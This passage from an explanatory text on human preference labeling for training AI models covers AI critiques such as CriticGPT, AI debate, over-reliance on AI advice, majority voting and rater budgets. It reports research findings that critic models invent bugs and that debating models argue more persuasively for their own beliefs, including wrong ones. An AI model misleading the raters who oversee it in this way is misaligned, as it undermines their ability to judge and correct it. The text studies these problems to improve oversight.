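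The test needs more judgments than a comparison between unaided groups because, when raters get nearly all aligned pairs right, the few remaining mistakes give only a rough estimate of s. A project with results like these would need about 1,200 judgments of each kind of pair in each group, rather than the earlier figure of 700, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.3. Pairs that differ only in polish would help here too.

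The same groups can show whether citations sway raters. Each group compares two versions of one answer, identical except that one has three irrelevant citations. If unaided raters choose the version with citations 60% of the time, the citations have a weight of 0.41. If raters who can see the quoted passages choose it only 50% of the time, the passages have removed the citations' influence.

The project should keep pay and time limits the same for all groups and record whether raters open the evidence. If most of them never do and the groups' results don't differ, the project will have learned little about whether reading the evidence would have helped.

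## Giving raters AI critiques and verdicts

A quotation leaves the conclusion to the rater, but some AI aids argue for a conclusion or state one. These aids can save the rater more work, but they also add another piece of persuasive text to judge.

| Aid | Example for the long New Orleans answer | What the rater still has to check | How its look can sway the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | "The negotiators signed before the battle" | Whether the fault is real, and whether the critique missed a worse one | An answer with four complaints looks worse than an answer with one |
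| Verdict with a confidence score | "Incorrect, 94% confident" | Everything, because the verdict contains no evidence | A precise number looks like the result of a check |
| Two opposing arguments | One case for "Before" and one for "After" | The claims on which the two cases conflict | The better-written case seems more likely to be true |

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries. Raters listed every fault they could find in a summary, reading only as much of the original passage as they needed. When assisted, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, sometimes deliberately planting a flaw that was hard to spot. The table shows the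 results for the planted flaws.

| Result | No critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters found more real faults in about the same time but still missed more than half of the planted ones. Invalid complaints also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because raters made more complaints overall and the share that were valid hardly changed.

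Most of the model's critiques were about omissions from a summary. Such a critique may be fair, but it also gives the rater a reason to prefer a longer summary. Critiques could therefore both help raters find errors and strengthen their preference for length. Saunders and colleagues did not test this.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT on their ratings. Knowing where the bug was helped the contractors agree on which critiques were good.

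The team compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. They also preferred, 60% of the time, reviews by contractors with CriticGPT's help to those by contractors working alone.

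CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist, and more trivial ones, than the contractors did. Contractors working with it fell in between, because they often deleted its comments. The team could adjust the balance by having CriticGPT write many possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of problems raised}$$

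A larger λ favours longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also report more false ones. Suppose a program has one serious bug, and each comment has a 25% chance of identifying it and a 15% chance of describing a bug that isn't there. Two comments would identify the real bug 44% of the time and include at least one false bug 28% of the time. With five comments, the figures are 76% and 56%. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best preference labels. The best balance depends partly on how quickly raters can dismiss a false complaint.

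The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. If CriticGPT had flagged half of the "flawless" answers, the figure for all of them would be 12%. Some second raters may also have accepted faults that CriticGPT invented.

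Both teams tested model critiques on comparisons, the task that produces preference labels, and neither found a clear benefit. Saunders and colleagues treated the majority view of five unassisted raters as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was small enough that it could have been due to chance. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair without running the code. Critiques from an early version of their model made no significant difference, probably because the model could not find the bugs in such hard problems.

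These models are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current critics. Later research has looked more at AI judges and at debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately with a debate than when it sees the answer alone or hears from a single adviser.

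### Explanations that may be wrong

A verdict often comes with an explanation, which gives the rater something to check but also makes a wrong verdict more convincing. In 2023, Si and colleagues compared model-written explanations, some of them wrong, with retrieved passages as fact-checking aids. According to Jain and colleagues, retrieved passages avoided over-reliance. Explanations that argued both sides also reduced it, but made people more likely to reject correct advice.

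Confidence scores are meant to show raters when a verdict is doubtful. Jain and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that numerical scores do not reliably help people decide when to trust an AI system and can make over-reliance worse. The scores in their own experiment also seemed to make it worse.

Raters who see the same advice may also agree more without being more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored all four ratings, though a trial with only one paper is weak evidence.

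### Questioning the model that gave the answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, reported in *Confirmation bias*, of people who knew that an AI system was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They estimated the probability of each option, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then revised their estimates. They could not use outside sources. GPT-3.5's first guess was right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it.

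Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but accepting every guess would have given them 75%. When the guess was wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants (38%) chose the correct option.

The formulas for the surface weight can separate deference from judgment if the model's guess is substituted for polish. Participants moved towards the guess by 1.51 log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong, which implies a pull of about 1.16 towards the guess and about 0.36 towards the truth.

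Reading both arguments reduced the guess's influence. Participants who had read them moved towards the guess by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the others, and were more accurate when the guess was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong guess. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from facts it supplied, or both. One method was to clear the conversation and rephrase the question. In another 20, the model had simply switched to supporting the correct option. The rest involved slips, prior knowledge, a broken rule or luck. Looking for contradictions may become less useful as models become more consistent.

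### Research after seeing the answer

The second study gave people much better conditions for checking answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers recorded a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

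| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI help (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were no more accurate on average than someone who had accepted every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among freelancers who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even one that did not settle the question. A rater might do the same after confirming only the date of the Battle of New Orleans.

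The research questions may have failed because many of them were poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Two of the ten people without AI help scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but seeing the same answers may have pulled both weak and strong researchers towards GPT-4's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues do not report what the two best researchers did differently. A model they trained on records of the pair's searches did no better than a model asked the questions directly.

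### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) tested debates about a text that only the debaters, not the judge, could read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan et al. also found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

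These results may not carry over to raters who can read the source. Judges in these experiments saw the text only through the debate, so each debater could reveal facts the other had left out. A rater with the Treaty of Ghent on screen can look up the date without hearing either side. An adviser who is wrong half the time is also easy to beat, because a judge who always follows it will score 50%. A judge who always followed GPT-4 in the second study by Recchia and colleagues would have scored 75%. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern model that chose its own answer and argued for it.

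A debate may also be uneven. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. This helps the judge when the model's belief is true, but makes the wrong side more persuasive when it is false.

### A human debate experiment from 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates without a hidden text. Their experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well, such as supersonic aircraft. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that read one adviser's case, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

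The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started well below chance. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. On that basis, the 95% interval for accuracy after debate runs from about 48% to 68%, so these judges may have done no better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

People who felt sure after a debate were right more often. Across the conditions with debates between the same models, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A project could send the less confident judgments to a specialist, but it should test this first, because the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers too.

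Debates also take time to read. These ran to as many as 600 words, which takes 2.4 minutes at 250 words a minute. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters needed about that long to check a sentence.

None of these experiments varied the polish of the answers separately from their correctness, so they cannot show whether critiques, verdicts or debates change how much weight raters give to surface features.

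### Collecting the rater's own judgment first

Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. Recording that decision also gives the project a label made without AI help and shows how often the advice changes raters' minds.

Having raters record an initial guess may not stop them from deferring to AI advice. Participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues recorded a guess before seeing the model's answer, and still deferred to that answer. They had not yet done any research, so they had little reason to defend their guess. A project could instead have raters check the disputed claim and record a choice before seeing the advice. This order might make some raters cling to their first choice, so the project should test it against showing the advice before raters check the claim.

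Raters should also see evidence before conclusions. For the New Orleans pair, the rater could first see the quotation about the signing, choose an answer, and then read a critique. If the critique changes the rater's mind, the rater should name the claim that changed it and say how they confirmed that claim. When raters read opposing arguments, the project should vary which one comes first, since Carro and colleagues cite evidence that judges can favour the side that speaks second.

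### Testing with deliberately wrong advice

To measure over-reliance, a project can randomly attach correct advice to some gold items and wrong advice to others. The invented results below come from 200 judgments with correct advice and 200 with wrong advice, by raters who were right 70% of the time before seeing any advice.

| Result | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice and still right after it | 140 of 140 | 84 of 140 |
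| Wrong before the advice but right after it | 40 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Accuracy after the advice | 90% | 42% |

Wrong advice turned 40% of the correct judgments into mistakes. Whether the aid is still worth using depends on how often its advice is right. Let U be accuracy without advice, R accuracy with correct advice and W accuracy with wrong advice. The aid raises overall accuracy if its advice is right more often than

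$$\frac{U - W}{R - W} = \frac{70 - 42}{90 - 42} \approx 58\%$$

On the low-confidence sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. An aid with the effects in the table would raise accuracy on those sentences by only about one point.

As with other shared biases, a majority vote makes this worse. If five raters all see the same wrong advice, their majority will be right only 35% of the time.

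The project should attach wrong advice to both aligned and conflict pairs. On a conflict pair, the wrong advice recommends the more polished answer. If wrong advice changes far more correct judgments on conflict pairs than on aligned pairs, raters probably believe it mainly when it recommends the answer that already looked better. The project can also show one group a plain version of a wrong critique and another group a polished version of the same critique, to measure how much the critique's style matters.

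Raters should know that some of the advice is deliberately wrong, and the project should keep the labels they give after seeing that advice out of training. Too much wrong advice would teach raters to distrust an aid that is usually right. If the aid is normally wrong on 10% of items and the test keeps to that rate, collecting 200 judgments with wrong advice takes 2,000 assisted judgments.

The threshold rises as raters gain skill, which is another reason to retest. Suppose that after three months they are right 80% of the time without advice, 92% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The aid now has to be right more than 71% of the time to help them. An aid that was right 65% of the time would have helped them when they started, but would now make them less accurate.

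## Dividing a fixed budget between more labels and more careful ones

One label from a rater who spends ten minutes checking costs as much as five labels from raters who spend two minutes each. The better choice depends on the mistakes the quick raters make.

### What a majority vote corrects

Suppose five raters judge a pair, each has probability p of choosing the correct answer, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right with probability

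$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

If five raters vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, as can happen on conflict pairs, the majority vote is right 32% of the time.

| Each rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 61% | 66% | 70% |
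| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

On a conflict pair where quick raters are correct 40% of the time, one careful label with 70% accuracy is far better than five quick ones. Five quick labels would match it only if each quick rater were correct about 61% of the time.

A project that knows only its raters' average accuracy can miss this. Suppose 80% of pairs are aligned, and raters are right on 77.5% of those and 40% of the conflict pairs, for an average of 70%. Five votes per pair then raise overall accuracy to 80%, not the 84% in the table, and lower accuracy on conflict pairs from 40% to 32%.

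### What independence means

*Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) sets out the assumptions behind this kind of calculation. Each vote should come from a new, randomly chosen rater who has not seen the other votes. Raters can differ in accuracy. If half the pool is right 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the votes behave as if every rater were right 70% of the time.

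Raters can meet these conditions and still share a bias, as in the 40% row of the table.

Extra votes add less information when raters aren't independent, as when they see earlier votes, consult the same chatbot or read the same misleading web page. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. That falls to 77% if all five in effect repeat one person's judgment on half of the items. Real gains can be smaller still. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, while five independent raters with 75.1% accuracy on every sentence would have reached about 90%.

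### Stopping when one answer leads

A project can save money by collecting votes one at a time and stopping when one answer leads by a set margin, δ. Each correct vote moves the lead one step towards the correct answer, and each wrong vote moves it one step away. This is the classic "gambler's ruin" problem, and its solution gives the chance that the correct answer wins:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\varphi^{\delta}}{1+\varphi^{\delta}}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

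If each rater is right 70% of the time and voting stops once one answer leads by two votes, the result is right 84% of the time after an average of 3.4 votes. A fixed panel of five is about as accurate, so the stopping rule needs only about two thirds as many votes. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, also found that adding raters until enough of them agreed was more efficient than using a fixed number.

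On pairs where raters are right 40% of the time, the same rule is right 31% of the time after an average of 3.8 votes. These pairs need only slightly more votes than the others, so the project cannot identify them by vote count.

Under this formula, a vote margin of δ multiplies one rater's log-odds of a correct result by δ, so a margin of two doubles the weights on both correctness and polish. For the raters in the earlier pilot, c rises from 1.38 to 2.76 and s from 1.06 to 2.12. Accuracy improves to 99% on aligned pairs and 66% on conflict pairs, but polish still counts about three quarters as much as correctness.

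Individual votes are therefore worth keeping, because collapsing them into a majority label can make a weak preference look stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every rater's label. On MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, the majority-label model gave the higher-scoring answer a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 58% for the model trained on every label.

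### How many raters an item needs

In *Forest vs Tree*, Google researchers Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this question for tasks where people legitimately disagree. They simulated ratings based on five datasets, including judgments of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They then looked for the combination of items and raters per item that needed the fewest total ratings to reliably tell two AI models apart. About 1,000 ratings were enough on at least one measure for every dataset, usually with more than ten raters per item.

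The best split depends on what is being measured. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a later summary, recommends more items if the goal is to match the majority verdict, and more raters per item if the goal is to capture the range of opinion. A comment that 55% of people find toxic has the same majority label as one that 95% find toxic, and only a larger panel can distinguish them.

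Even more raters may be needed when the same people judge many items, because each person brings the same habits to every item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked raters' behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item on one measure rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments.

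These numbers do not apply to factual preference labels. In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, the correct labels are simulated votes from the same population. If 70 of 100 raters choose the long New Orleans answer, this method treats the 70–30 split as the correct result. Adding raters would measure that split more precisely, but it would not establish when the negotiators signed the treaty.

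Other studies favour spreading labels across items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were more consistent when a set of documents was rated once than when half as many were rated twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. The second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first extra label. Both studies measure how well labels predict or reproduce other labels, so labels can score well even when all raters share a bias.

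### Working out a budget

A project can decide where to spend its money in four steps:

1. Pilot each set of working conditions on aligned and conflict pairs.
2. Estimate accuracy separately for each type of item.
3. Work out what one label costs under each condition, including the time spent checking.
4. Buy slower or better-equipped labels first where they add the most correct answers per dollar.

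Staff must be able to recognise the types in step 2 without knowing which answer is correct. For example, they could sort pairs by subject, or by whether a short search could settle the disagreement between the answers.

A hypothetical project has a budget of $34,000. A quick label takes two minutes and costs $1. A careful label takes ten minutes and costs $5, and its rater has a search tool and is paid by the hour. The pilot costs $4,000, of which $1,600 pays specialists to prepare 40 questions at $40 each and $2,400 pays raters to make 100 judgments for each of the eight figures below.

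| Type of item | Quick, aligned | Quick, conflict | Careful, aligned | Careful, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 96% | 80% | 97% | 90% |
| Hard to check | 90% | 40% | 95% | 70% |

With 100 independent judgments, the 95% interval around the 40% figure runs from about 30% to 50%, so the project can be fairly confident that extra quick votes will not help on those pairs.

Suppose a fifth of the ordinary pairs of each type are conflict pairs. Careful labeling then raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on hard items and from 92.8% to 95.6% on easy ones. Each careful label costs $4 more than a quick one, so each additional correct label costs $40 on hard items and about $143 on easy ones. The project should buy careful labels for the hard items first.

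The table compares five ways to spend the remaining $30,000, with equal numbers of easy and hard pairs in each.

| Plan | Pairs labeled | Correct overall | Correct on conflict pairs | Errors favouring the polished answer | Errors favouring the plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick label each | 30,000 | 86% | 60% | 2,400 | 1,680 |
| Majority of three quick labels | 10,000 | 91% | 62% | 752 | 131 |
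| One quick label on easy pairs, five on hard | 10,000 | 89% | 56% | 883 | 194 |
| One quick label on easy pairs, one careful on hard | 10,000 | 91% | 75% | 500 | 360 |
| One careful label each | 6,000 | 93% | 80% | 240 | 192 |

The second and fourth plans have almost the same overall accuracy, but their errors differ. With three quick labels, errors that favour the polished answer outnumber the others by nearly six to one. With careful labels on the hard pairs, the ratio is about 1.4 to one, so a reward model trained on them is less likely to learn to favour polish.

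The 30,000 single labels may still be a reasonable choice for training, because a reward model averages out random errors across many pairs. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis note that machine learning often doesn't require repeated labels on each training item, and they focus on other uses, such as building benchmarks. But averaging does not remove the quick raters' preference for polish. The fourth plan is probably the best choice if that preference is the main concern and the project needs all 10,000 pairs.

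### Letting a model choose the items

Sorting items by hand takes time, so a project may use a model to choose which ones need a person. Jain and colleagues did this by giving people the cases where their AI fact-checker was least confident. They say accuracy improved because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI.

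Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, applied a similar idea to preference labels. GPT-4o labeled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice above the other answer. A large positive gap suggested that the label was right. Where the reward model scored the rejected answer much higher, they reversed the label automatically. People labeled the doubtful pairs next to those in the ranking. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeated the process.

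They tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, and TL;DR, a set of summaries.

| Result | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Match with human choices, GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Match with human choices, after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate of a model trained with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with the same number of random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
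| Win rate with human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against a model with no preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Choosing the right pairs clearly helped, since labeling the same number of random pairs raised the win rate much less.

The claim that this method matches full human annotation needs qualifying, because the accuracy figures measure how well it reproduces human labels already in the datasets. In Anthropic's data, workers often preferred answers with broken links, and a method that reproduced their choices perfectly would also reproduce that preference.

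Labeling a small share of the pairs can also take a much larger share of the effort. If doubtful pairs take five times as long to judge as the average pair, labeling only the most doubtful 6% takes 30% of the time needed to label every pair. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), which likewise recommends labeling the pairs with the smallest predicted score gaps, acknowledges that it assumed every pair costs the same to label.

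Sending people the pairs with small score gaps can help them find conflict pairs, but only if the reward model's scores partly track correctness. A model fitted to the earlier pilot would score the two answers 2.44 points apart on aligned pairs and 0.32 points apart on conflict pairs, so people would see mostly conflict pairs. But if raters chose the polished wrong answer 80% of the time, the model would score it 1.39 points above the correct one, and nobody would review the pair. A project should therefore also send people a random sample of pairs with large gaps.

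### Removing unreliable raters

A project can discard its worst labels instead of buying better ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects harm ratings. They used the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful).

Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the ratio of how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, to how much they varied within random groups of prompts that the person had rated. They kept the half of raters with the lowest ratios. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five of these raters and compared their majority verdict with that of five people drawn from all the raters.

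The paper's abstract reports that filtering changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%, and another 11 prompts for the opposite filter, which kept only the less consistent half. The two total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure may combine them. Some verdicts on borderline prompts would change simply because different people voted.

The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering shifted the labels toward greater harm. But some raters may score as inconsistent because they draw careful distinctions. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from benign to dangerous. A rater who separates the safe questions about self-harm from the dangerous ones will have varied ratings within that theme, while one who rates them all at 100 will look perfectly consistent. Without correct answers, we can't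 tell which rater is better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

Repeating identical items is a cleaner test. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats identify people who answer at random, but they don't catch someone who always picks the longer answer, because that person's choices are consistent.

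Filtering out raters who often disagree with others can make labels less accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 raters always choose the more polished answer, while the other 30 check the answers and are right 95% of the time. If the polished answer is the better one in 80% of pairs, the first group will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 93% of the time, and the raters who check will agree 81% of the time. A project that removes everyone below 85% will therefore remove all the raters who check. On pairs where the polished answer is worse, the share of correct labels will fall from 28.5% to zero, while overall agreement between raters will rise to 100%.

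Gold items are a safer basis for removing raters, provided the project averages accuracy on aligned pairs with accuracy on conflict pairs, as it should when paying bonuses. The project can also weight votes instead of removing anyone. If mistakes are independent, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds that the rater is right. A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, just enough to outvote five raters with 60% accuracy.
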